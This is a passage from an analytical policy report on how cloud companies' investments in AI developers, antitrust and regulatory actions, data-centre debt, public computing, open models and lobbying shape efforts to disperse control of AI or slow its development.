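| Google and Anthropic | 14% in early 2025; $10 billion more in April 2026, with up to $30 billion to follow | Up to one million Google chips under a 2025 deal, with more capacity from 2027 | Sells Claude to its own cloud customers; no votes or board seats as of early 2025 |

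Most of these figures come from the companies' own announcements and filings. The New York Times revealed Google's 14% stake in March 2025, citing court documents. Both developers have issued many new shares since, so the older percentages are a poor guide to current holdings. A 1% stake in OpenAI would be worth $12.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation the company sought in autumn 2026.

The partnerships have become less exclusive. In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud and capped the total revenue OpenAI would share with Microsoft. Amazon had already agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud. In November 2025, Microsoft promised Anthropic up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

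A cloud provider with shares in two competing AI companies worries less about which one wins than about anything that makes both spend less. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for about $280 billion, or 45%, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of contracted commercial sales. If a slowdown left OpenAI unable to pay, Microsoft would lose part of both that backlog and its investment.

### Following one dollar

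Critics call these deals circular financing, because some of the money a cloud company invests comes back to it as revenue. Amazon's cloud business had sales of $128.7 billion and an operating profit of $45.6 billion in 2025, according to IT之家's *路透社：亚马逊 / 微软最赚钱的云业务在欧洲恐将列入“守门人”，面临最严监管*. It therefore earned about 35 cents on each dollar of sales. At that margin, a dollar could travel as follows:

1. Amazon pays a developer $1 for new shares. Amazon's accounts show an investment, not an expense.
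2. The developer pays the $1 to Amazon to rent chips, and Amazon records $1 of revenue.
3. Amazon uses about 65 cents' worth of electricity, staff time and equipment to provide the service, and reports 35 cents of operating profit.
4. Amazon has its dollar back, less the 65 cents, and owns shares for which it nominally paid $1.

In effect, Amazon has exchanged computing that cost it 65 cents for $1 of shares. It loses 65 cents if the shares become worthless and gains $1.35 if they double in value. The margin on a very large AI contract is probably lower than Amazon's average, so the shares probably cost it more than 65 cents.

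This circular flow of money shows that Amazon was willing to accept shares as payment for computing, but not whether anyone outside the two companies wants the developer's product. Similarly, breweries have long lent money to pubs that sell their beer, and whether such a loan makes sense depends on how many customers the pub has.

Only part of the AI companies' cloud spending can be circular, because the cloud companies' investments are much smaller than the AI companies' commitments. If OpenAI had saved all of Microsoft's $13 billion, it could pay for about 5% of its $250 billion commitment to Microsoft. Amazon's investment in Anthropic, which could reach $33 billion, would cover at most a third of Anthropic's $100 billion commitment to Amazon. OpenAI could use Amazon's money to cover about 36% of its $138 billion of contracts with Amazon. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or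 other investors.

Anthropic's rapid sales growth in 2026 is good evidence of real demand for its current products. It is much weaker evidence about demand in the years ahead, for which Anthropic has made very large commitments to buy compute. Circular deals mislead investors most when investors treat such commitments as proof of future demand, because a developer can meet commitments that large only if its sales keep growing.

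Rising valuations of AI developers also increase the cloud companies' reported profits. In the third quarter of 2025 Amazon reported net income of $21.2 billion, which included a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion from its investment in Anthropic. Amazon recorded this gain without selling its shares, by raising the value of its stake after other investors paid more for Anthropic shares. A slowdown that lowered developers' valuations would reverse such gains even if the cloud companies had not yet lost any data-centre customers.

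### Three remedies and what each would cost

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for rules that shape the market in advance, whereas antitrust law usually acts one lawsuit at a time, after a company has done harm. They also reject the common objection that AI changes too quickly to regulate. Applications change every month, but the supply chain beneath them has stayed fairly stable, and waiting gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves.

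The main remedies Sitaraman and Narechania propose come from the law of railways, telephones and other utilities. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter version of their argument, explains how each would apply to the cloud.

| Remedy | What a cloud company would have to do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Give up either its cloud or its AI models and applications | Its stakes in developers, the savings from running both businesses together, and any advantage it can give its own models |
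| Non-discrimination | Offer every customer the same published prices and terms, including its own AI division | Priority for its own models when chips are scarce, and special discounts for favoured developers |
| Interoperability | Make its services work with competitors' services, so that customers can move or use several clouds | Customers who stay only because leaving is difficult |

Congress imposed a separation on the railways in 1906 by barring them from carrying goods they had produced themselves, except timber, because a railway that owned a coal mine could charge rival mines more or leave their coal in the yard. Google is in a similar position when it rents chips to Anthropic while training its own Gemini models. Sitaraman and Narechania like separation partly because it is easy to enforce. An inspector only has to check whether a company owns the forbidden business, whereas enforcing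 a non-discrimination rule means monitoring how the company treats each customer.

A non-discrimination rule hurts a cloud company most when chips are scarce. Suppose a provider has 100,000 chips, its own AI division wants 60,000, and outside developers want 80,000. Without such a rule, the provider can give its division all 60,000 and leave 40,000 for the others. If it had to share the chips in proportion to demand, its division would get about 43,000 and the outside developers 57,000. The provider would collect the same rent, but its own models would fall behind schedule.

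Interoperability threatens revenue more slowly. The best-known obstacle to it is the egress fee, which a customer pays to move data out of a cloud. At an illustrative 5 cents per gigabyte, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs $50,000. A company that spends $10 million a year on cloud services is unlikely to stay with its provider just to avoid that fee. Rewriting its software and retraining its engineers could cost far more. The fee matters more to a company that uses two clouds at once, since moving a petabyte between them every month would cost $600,000 a year.

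Sitaraman and Narechania also suggest licensing rules that would make cloud companies identify their customers, as banks must. A government could use such rules to learn who is training a large model, which would help it enforce a slowdown. A provider that owns shares in a developer has less reason to report that developer, so separation might make these checks more reliable.

### The case for leaving them together

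Cloud companies defend the present arrangement on three main grounds: scale, integration and developers' need for capital.

Scale lowers costs because a large company can spread a fixed expense over more units. If designing an AI chip costs $1 billion, that adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip if the company makes a million, and $20,000 if it makes 50,000. This is a good argument against splitting one large cloud into several small ones, but a weak one against separating a cloud from an AI developer, because the cloud could stay just as large. Narechania and Sitaraman treat high capital costs and economies of scale as features that AI shares with public utilities, and therefore as reasons for access rules.

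The case for integration is stronger. Suppose one company owns both the only suitable cloud and the only good model. If it charges P dollars a month, (100 − P) million people subscribe. Ignoring running costs, it earns the most at $50, with 50 million subscribers.

Suppose the company is instead split into a cloud company and a developer. If the cloud company charges the developer w dollars per subscriber, the developer's most profitable price is (100 + w)/2. Given that response, the cloud company earns the most by setting w at $50. The developer then charges $75 and has only 25 million subscribers. Combined monthly revenue falls from $2.5 billion to $1.875 billion, and each customer pays more. Economists call this double marginalisation, because two companies each add a profit margin to the same product.

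The harm depends on weak competition among both developers and clouds. If several developers competed closely, they would charge little more than the $50 they paid for computing, and the price would hardly rise. If several clouds competed as well, the price would fall. Frontier developers do compete, and customers can choose between at least three large clouds, so the example exaggerates how much separation would raise prices. It still shows why breaking up an integrated company can raise prices for the customers it was meant to help.

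AI developers needed tens of billions of dollars before they had profits to attract ordinary lenders, and cloud companies supplied both the money and the chips. Small start-ups may still have few other sources of capital, but Anthropic's record stock listing suggests that the leading developers can now raise it elsewhere. They would have more trouble replacing the cloud companies' computing power, but separation would let them keep buying it.

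The companies also deny that customers lack choice. Microsoft called the cloud market "intensely competitive" and pointed to investment by Google and Oracle, according to City AM's *CMA launches investigation into Microsoft amid cloud contract crackdown*. ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks 'deterring European investment and innovation'* reports Amazon's argument that European customers have more choice and lower prices than ever, and that more regulation could deter investment. The warning about investment is plausible if regulators set prices too low to cover the cost of new data centres. People who want a slowdown might not mind, since fewer data centres would also slow AI progress.

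### What regulators have done about the cloud

In the United States, the FTC studied the three partnerships in the table above but the study imposed no obligations on the companies. The staff report, published in January 2025, used documents the FTC had ordered the companies to hand over. FTC staff found that the cloud companies had received shares in the developers, rights to some of their revenue and, in some cases, exclusivity or a degree of control. Some deals required the developer to spend much of the investment on its partner's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to switch clouds, limit other companies' access to computing and talent, and give the cloud partner sensitive information that its competitors lacked.

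The report did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, dissented from part of it. The agency has also been investigating Microsoft's software licences, in an inquiry that began under President Biden, according to *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026). Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the FTC was questioning Microsoft's competitors about the company's cloud and AI practices.

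Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went further in its findings than in its remedies. By March 2025 it had decided that none of the three partnerships qualified for a full merger investigation. Its separate inquiry into cloud services, which ended in July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40% of British customers' spending and held significant market power. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year, according to TechRadar's *Public procurement needs a route out of Microsoft lock-in*, an opinion article that cites the inquiry.

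The inquiry also found that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its software than it charged customers of its own cloud. A business may therefore pay more to run Microsoft's database software on Amazon's machines than on Microsoft's. Amazon and Google agree with the regulator on this issue, though both would oppose being separated from their own AI businesses.

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow it to impose binding rules on them. The board chose to negotiate instead. Its chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the two companies offered in March to drop egress fees for customers who switch, lower the fees for customers who use several clouds,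 and connect their data centres directly to each other and to Google's.

These concessions were fairly cheap. Both companies had already offered some departing customers free data transfers in 2024, and the fees are small compared with the cost of rewriting software. The CMA reported no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, which it thought was reducing competition between clouds. Still, the voluntary changes came quickly, while a formal investigation could have taken many months to change anything.

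In October the CMA said that both companies had made meaningful improvements but needed to do more. It proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, including Office and Windows, and has until 13 February 2027 to decide, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). That status could eventually lead to rules on licensing. Cloud services remain under voluntary arrangements, though the CMA could still open a formal investigation. According to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), the agency began collecting evidence on 19 November on two technical obstacles to using several clouds. It plans another update in spring 2027.

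The European Union is closer to binding rules. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms through which other businesses reach their customers. The European Commission began investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services on 18 November 2025. Neither service met the act's numerical thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU, but in June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers because they are large and hard for customers to leave. It also said that AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*.

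By early October the Commission had drafted a decision and planned to name AWS and Azure as gatekeepers in November, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan (2026) in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*. On 30 November the decision was still weeks away, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, though unnamed sources expected the Commission to name both companies and mentioned new conditions specific to their clouds. The decision remained pending on 4 December. If the Commission names them, the companies will have six months to comply with limits on favouring their own services and duties to make data portable and services interoperable.

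These duties resemble two of the three remedies in the table. They do not include structural separation, so Microsoft could keep its shares in OpenAI. They would not cover Google's cloud, and Microsoft has complained that regulators are ignoring the growth of Google's cloud. The three companies share an interest in preventing a breakup, but any one of them can benefit from access rules that bind only the other two.

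### How Google kept its stake in Anthropic

An American court came closest to considering a separation in the Justice Department's internet search case against Google, filed in 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default, and he then had to choose a remedy.

In November 2024 the US Justice Department proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser. It also wanted Google to give up any investment in companies whose AI products might compete with search, which would have included Anthropic. The department was concerned because people were beginning to ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google. If Google owned part of these new competitors, it might influence them or profit from their success, and so suffer less from losing its monopoly.

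Anthropic asked the court to let it argue against the sale. It said a forced sale would lower its market value and make it harder to raise the money it needed. It added that this would help its larger rivals, including Google, which had its own AI laboratory.

If Google had sold its existing shares in Anthropic, the buyer would have paid Google, so no money would have left Anthropic. But a large shareholder forced to sell by a deadline has to accept a low price, and new investors may then refuse to pay more. Google would also have had less reason to give Anthropic money or favourable terms in future. Anthropic's argument was therefore reasonable for a private company in early 2025, but it would be weaker now that thousands of investors trade its shares every day.

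On 7 March 2025 the Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies. It said that evidence from AI companies had shown a risk of unintended consequences, and asked instead that Google notify the government before making new AI investments. Anthropic's objections probably mattered more than any leniency from the Trump administration, which still demanded the sale of Chrome. The sale of the AI stakes was meant to free companies like Anthropic from Google's influence, and that was hard to justify after Anthropic told the court it would be worse off.

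When Judge Mehta announced his remedy on 2 September 2025, he wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". At the first trial in 2023, nobody had presented chatbots as a serious near-term threat to Google's search engine. By the 2025 remedy hearings, he thought well-funded AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been in decades. He therefore refused to order the sale of Chrome and let Google keep paying other companies to put its products on their devices.

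AI also broadened the remedy in one respect. The ban on exclusive contracts covers Google's Gemini chatbot app as well as search, so Google cannot use the same tactic to win the chatbot market. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Both sides appealed early in 2026.

The court's reasoning is awkward for supporters of dispersal because Microsoft, Amazon and Google had funded much of the competition that persuaded the judge to be cautious. Their investments helped create real rivals in search but also made those rivals dependent on the three cloud companies. Because the case was about search, the judge could consider the new competition but had little power over the dependence. The case also took almost five years from lawsuit to remedy, which supports Narechania and Sitaraman's preference for rules made in advance.

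### How debt gives more people a stake in growth

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres, and planned to spend more in 2026. They paid for most of this from profits, but they and other companies are also borrowing, which spreads the risk to people who have never bought shares in an AI company.

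In October 2025 Meta set up a joint venture for its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20%. The venture raised most of the money by selling bonds to investors, and Meta rents the buildings. The first lease lasts only four years, but Meta has guaranteed investors a payment if it leaves and the property has lost too much value. Most of the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet, while the investors rely on Meta for the rent.

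When a data centre is financed partly with debt, the owners bear the first losses and the lenders bear the rest. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, of which the owners borrow $8 billion. If a slowdown reduces its value by 15%, the owners lose $1.5 billion of their $2 billion and the lenders lose nothing. If the value falls by 40%, the owners lose everything and the lenders lose $2 billion. The lenders may be insurers or pension funds, whose customers don't know that their money was lent to a data centre.

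The few owners of these data centres can organise against a slowdown, as Olson's theory predicts. Most pension savers will not, because there are so many of them, though politicians have reason to protect them anyway, especially if share prices fall shortly before an election. A cloud company opposing a cap on AI can then cite retirement savings and construction jobs as well as its own profits. But households might pay less for electricity if data centres used less of it, and other industries might find it easier to borrow.

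Some politicians worry that the government would rescue AI companies in a crash. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance AI infrastructure, but she soon withdrew the remark. Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks at the White House said there would be no federal bailout.

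House Democrats prepared a resolution against such a rescue in October 2026. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, leads the effort with Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the Financial Services Committee. In the draft, Casar (2026) opposes using emergency Federal Reserve loans, debt guarantees or direct investment to save insolvent AI companies, or financial companies that fail because they lent to them. He wants these companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy instead, under rules that protect workers and pension savers and do not increase concentration. Without such rules, Amazon or Microsoft might buy a failed cloud company's data centres cheaply.

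The draft compares AI with the housing bubble that ended in 2008. It says that AI-related shares have produced as much as 75% of the S&P 500's returns since October 2022, and that ten or fewer AI companies are together worth over $27 trillion, more than 80% of America's annual output. The second figure sounds more alarming than it should, because it compares the total value of companies that sell worldwide with one country's annual output. Still, a 10% fall in those companies' shares would cost their owners $2.7 trillion, though falling shares alone are less likely than unpaid debts to cause a banking crisis.

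As of 28 October the sponsors had not introduced the resolution. Casar wanted it voted on early in the next Congress, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*, and the Democrats' victory in November makes a vote more likely. The resolution would only express the House's opinion, so it could not stop the Federal Reserve from lending, and a later Congress facing a crash could ignore it.

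A believable promise of no bailout would probably slow AI a little by itself. Lenders accept lower interest rates when they expect a rescue. Without that expectation they would charge more, and developers and cloud companies would build fewer data centres. But the promise could also make a legislated slowdown harder to pass, because lenders who expected no compensation would have more reason to fight it. Congress could reduce their opposition by phasing in a cap slowly enough for existing loans to be repaid, but that would give companies several more years to build.

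## Why public computing, open models and sovereign AI meet less resistance

Structural separation and access rules would take assets or advantages from cloud companies, but public computing, open-weight models and sovereign AI seldom take much from anyone. They give chip suppliers another buyer, builders a subsidy and software companies a free model to work with. By Olson's argument, this makes dispersal easier, because the gains go to a few organised companies while the cost is spread across many taxpayers. For example, the European Union wants to spend €10 billion of public money on AI data centres, or about €22 per resident.

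### Three public computing programmes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics access to computing, data and AI models. It began as a pilot in January 2024 with partners that included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that NSF is now making it permanent. NSF counts more than 25 private partners and over 800 research projects. The partners have little to fear from NAIRR, because many of the researchers could not have paid for the computing anyway, and some may later buy the products they learned to use.

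The programme has a small budget of its own. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes an award of $35 million over five years for a centre that will run a web portal, train users and coordinate the companies, universities and federal bodies that supply the computing. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. NAIRR has no published chip count. The National Research Platform, a related pool that NSF supports, joins over 1,400 graphics processors (the most common type of AI chip) at 84 organisations, according to NJEdge (2026).

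California has not built CalCompute, the public computing platform planned in SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI law. The law calls for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", preferably within the University of California, according to the text on Counsel Stack. This provision takes effect only when the legislature funds it, which has not happened, according to the project's website, California Compute. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May, so an independent group organised the planning consortium itself. Manifund's *CalCompute framework report research funding* seeks donations to write the report that the law requires by 1 January 2027. In June, meanwhile, California negotiated half-price access to Anthropic's Claude for its agencies.

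A state report in November proposed that CalCompute give independent researchers the computing they need to test advanced models. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organisations would fund this. Developers may resist the plan more than they resist NAIRR, because they would pay for it. The surcharge also might not raise much. If developers paid $50 million a year in such fees, a 10% surcharge would raise $5 million, enough for about 167 chips at an illustrative $30,000 each.

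The EU's plan is far larger. Private consortia will build and run up to seven "AI gigafactories", and EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, will join 18 member states in buying computing time from them. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public money as an "anchor customer", meaning a large early buyer whose orders encourage private investors to fund the rest. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry body, puts the minimum at 75,000 chips for each of four medium-sized sites and 100,000 for each of three large ones, or 600,000 in all.

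Most of the public money is uncertain. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* reports that a medium-sized project can receive €100 million from the EU in the first phase and €400 million in the second, while a large project can receive €200 million and €800 million. The total for all seven projects is €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second, and member states must match both sums. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that the second phase depends on an EU budget that governments have not yet agreed. The Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*.

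| Programme | Public money | Chips | Suppliers | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $35 million over five years for its operations centre | No published total | Over 25 private partners, plus federal and university centres | Running, and moving from pilot to permanent programme |
| CalCompute | None | None | None chosen | Planning report due on 1 January 2027 |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion, with only the first phase firm | At least 600,000 planned | Letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm | Bids due on 30 December 2026 (large sites) and 4 February 2027 (medium-sized) |

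Electrical power gives a rough comparison between these plans and private ones. ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports that Portugal has promised its proposed gigafactory a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes. That allows at most 260 megawatts. In September 2026, Epoch AI put SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre then operating, at about 946 megawatts, or 3.6 times that limit. Seven sites of the Portuguese size would have up to 1,820 megawatts in total, slightly less than two data centres the size of Colossus 2, and they may not open until late 2028.

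Critics of the gigafactories mostly object to the terms. No consortium had submitted a bid by 22 October, according to sources quoted in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). Tim Höttges, the chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, complains that the Commission expects up to 60% of a gigafactory's capacity to be reserved for public bodies, which he thinks would leave much of it idle. "Germany needs a gigafactory – Deutsche Telekom does not need one," he said, according to TelecomTV's *DT pumps €250m into AI factory expansion*. Fakti.bg reports that the tender requires an even split between training models and running them, while experts put demand at about 30% training and 70% running. If they are right, the gigafactories will mostly run models trained by others.

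Some European companies worry about who will control the AI gigafactories. The tender is open to companies from the United States, Britain, Japan and India, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026). In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, the European AI Forum supports the project but presses for European sovereignty in the choice of winners.

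American suppliers are backing a shared network of their own. National Compute, a new company whose supporters include chipmakers and the cloud companies Vultr and Crusoe, plans to give the Trump administration $100 million in computing credits for scientific research, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, which cites Politico. Its co-founder Anjney Midha believes there should be thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. Chip suppliers would welcome that many new companies, but a slowdown would then be much harder to organise.

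### Who wants open models

Meta can give models away more cheaply than OpenAI can because it earns its money from advertising, as Mark Zuckerberg pointed out in 2024. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In August 2026 Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower barriers to open models (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, 2026). Nvidia, which wants more users for its chips, also develops open models, called Nemotron.

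Developers that sell access to closed models have more to lose from releasing weights. Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 but keeps its best models closed, so it can compete for users who insist on open models without giving away its most valuable product. Before the release, it retrained one of the two to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of o3, a closed model OpenAI was already selling.

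The US government has moved towards supporting open models. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) recounts that under President Biden, a federal agency recommended that the government restrict access to some model weights if it found that the risks outweighed the benefits. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages developers to release open models, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In November 2026, his administration supported Jensen Huang partly as a protector of American open models, which suggests that it still favours them.

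Chinese developers now make the strongest open models. Xiaomi says its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on a widely used intelligence index in September, ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Open release suits Chinese companies commercially because a foreign business that would not send its data to a server in China may still download a Chinese model. The business then runs the model on its own chips, which helps because Chinese companies are short of chips.

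An open model is easier to download than to run. Kimi K2, an open Chinese model from 2025, has a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least eight chips, which would cost $240,000 at $30,000 each. A large university could buy them, but a school would have to rent them, probably from a cloud company. Greenberg Traurig notes that large technology companies keep control of hardware, cloud platforms and data even when models are open. The firm also says a company might use open models to gain market share and then switch to closed ones. Users could keep the old model, but it would soon fall behind newer ones.

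The main safety objection to open models is that nobody can recall released weights. If a closed model turns out to help people break into computer networks, its developer can block those users or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can't do either, and users can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. An open release can also intensify the race by helping weaker developers catch up.

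How much danger a release adds depends on what people can already download. A tenth model of similar ability adds little, so the releases that add the most danger are the first to reach a new level of dangerous capability. Tran cites research in which open language models trail closed ones by 5 to 12 months, and Epoch AI's more recent estimate is about four months. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, defenders may therefore have four months to a year before anyone can download a similar model.

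A government could use that time to strengthen defences and could forbid the release of models above a set level of danger. Most open models would still be available to universities and small companies. But the rule would have to bind the leading open developers, which are Chinese. If the United States acted alone, American users could download Chinese models instead, so officials who worry about Chinese influence tend to want more American open models.

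### Two sovereign data centres

In May 2025 the Emirati company G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, announced that it would build a data centre in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE, with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate it, using Nvidia's chips. The UAE also promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. The deal gave OpenAI more computing power, Nvidia a wealthy customer and the UAE a place in the industry. American critics worried mainly that the chips might end up serving China, with which G42 used to have close ties.

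G42 owns the site, so the Emirati government could shut it down, but running it without American help would be much harder. G42 needs American export licences for its chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. If the US government withdrew its permission, G42 could lose access to new chips and repairs, as well as the two companies that operate the data centre.

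Deutsche Telekom has more control over its much smaller "AI factory" in Munich, which it runs itself under German law. The site opened in February 2026 and was full seven months later. Customers include Siemens and Daimler Truck, according to Deutsche Telekom's *AI demand rises* (2026). The company is spending about €250 million to expand the site from 12 to 20 megawatts. Telekom decides whom to serve, and no American cloud company can disconnect its customers. But all the AI chips the company lists are Nvidia's, so an American export ban would stop the site from growing and, over several years, leave it out of date.

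European governments saw how this might happen in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a chip rule, since abandoned, that exempted close allies such as Germany from import limits but not Portugal or Czechia. Most countries without an exemption would have been limited to roughly 50,000 of the advanced chips of the time over about two years, with some exceptions. A single large gigafactory would have needed more than that. The EU's letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, which followed a trade deal with the United States, are meant to secure hardware for the gigafactories, but they cannot stop a later American government from restricting those companies' exports.

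Local companies can play a large part in a project without reducing this dependence. In the Czech gigafactory bid, the French company Bull would assemble Nvidia servers at a Foxconn factory in Pardubice, Lupa.cz reports. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a bid by Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to buy $1 billion of Nokia's shares and has also invested in Nscale.

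### Why Europe delayed its high-risk rules

A government that wants a domestic AI industry has more to lose from regulating AI. Suppose a safety rule is worth €1 billion a year to a country and costs AI companies €10 billion a year. If domestic companies bear 5% of that cost, the rule costs the country €500 million, which is less than its benefit. If they bear 20%, the rule costs the country €2 billion, and a government that counts only national gains and losses will reject it.

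The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" uses of AI, including in hiring and credit decisions. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

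Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not prepare properly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. This was a good reason to wait for the standards, and it would have applied even if Europe had no AI companies.

The other main argument was that strict rules would leave Europe further behind. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act. TelecomTV reports that Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, said "We're regulating things to death in Europe" when Telekom announced its expansion in Munich.

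The evidence that the rules hold Europe back is weaker. Tran cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups expected the act to slow innovation, and 16% considered stopping AI development or moving abroad. But the survey took place before the EU had settled the act's final text, and it asked companies about a law they had an interest in weakening. Europe would still lack capital and computing even if the high-risk rules disappeared. The delay also means that people whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job or loan must wait longer for protection, and companies that prepared on time may decide to wait for another extension next time.

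The postponed rules also have little to do with slowing frontier development, because they govern how companies use AI in particular settings. The act's duties on developers of general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025. Still, Europe's experience suggests how a government might respond to a proposed slowdown once it has spent billions on data centres and needs customers for them.

Dependence on foreign suppliers can discourage regulation too. A government that relies on American chips and models has to consider whether regulating American companies might lead Washington to retaliate through trade or export policy. More domestic capacity would reduce that worry. It would help regulation most if the government used some of it to test models, as California's November report proposes, and did not rely on the same companies for both computing and advice.

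### When these projects disperse control

One test of how far a project disperses control is what would happen if its main supplier stopped cooperating. People who had downloaded an open model could keep using it on their own chips. Telekom could keep serving its customers in Munich for several years with the chips it has. Stargate UAE would lose its operators, and California's agencies would lose access to Claude. By this test, open models disperse control the most, although their users still need chips and have no say in the next model.

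Who decides how to use the computing also matters. NAIRR owns little, but its researchers can study questions that no company would pay them to study, including flaws in the products of NAIRR's own partners. A gigafactory that gave universities and small companies computing time on similar terms would disperse control, even if it ran on Nvidia's chips. But if it rented most of its capacity to one American developer, European subsidies would mainly increase that developer's supply of computing.

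None of this makes the chip market more competitive. Suppose the world buys 100 AI chips a year and Nvidia sells 86 of them. If governments buy ten more, all from Nvidia, its share rises to 87.3% (96 of 110). Its contribution to the concentration index rises from 7,396 to about 7,617, even though more organisations now own data centres. New data centres also don't reduce concentration further up the supply chain, where it is higher.

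Public buyers could reduce Nvidia's share only by ordering from other chipmakers. The EU will let gigafactories spend part of their hardware budgets with European start-ups, and ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports hopes that Europe will eventually design and make its own AI processors. The early chips would probably be slower or more expensive, and customers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's. Taxpayers would have to cover the extra cost for years, and Nvidia would have less reason to support the plan.

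## How lobbying, election money and federal preemption shape AI law

Laws that restrict AI developers have always had organised opponents, while subsidies for public computing have organised supporters and few organised opponents. Until recently, supporters of restrictions had little money. In 2026 technology investors and executives paid for one campaign for stricter rules and another against them. The campaign for stricter rules spent more, and most voters seemed to share its worries, but by early December Congress had not passed a law that would let the government stop a dangerous model.

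### How companies influence a bill

The most familiar way companies influence AI law is lobbying, in which they pay specialists to argue their case to legislators and officials. Federal disclosure filings for 2025 show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying, and Meta spent about $26 million. The filings do not separate spending on AI from spending on other issues, and they exclude lobbying in the states.

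Trade associations lobby for many companies, and they often lose. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill in Connecticut, at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

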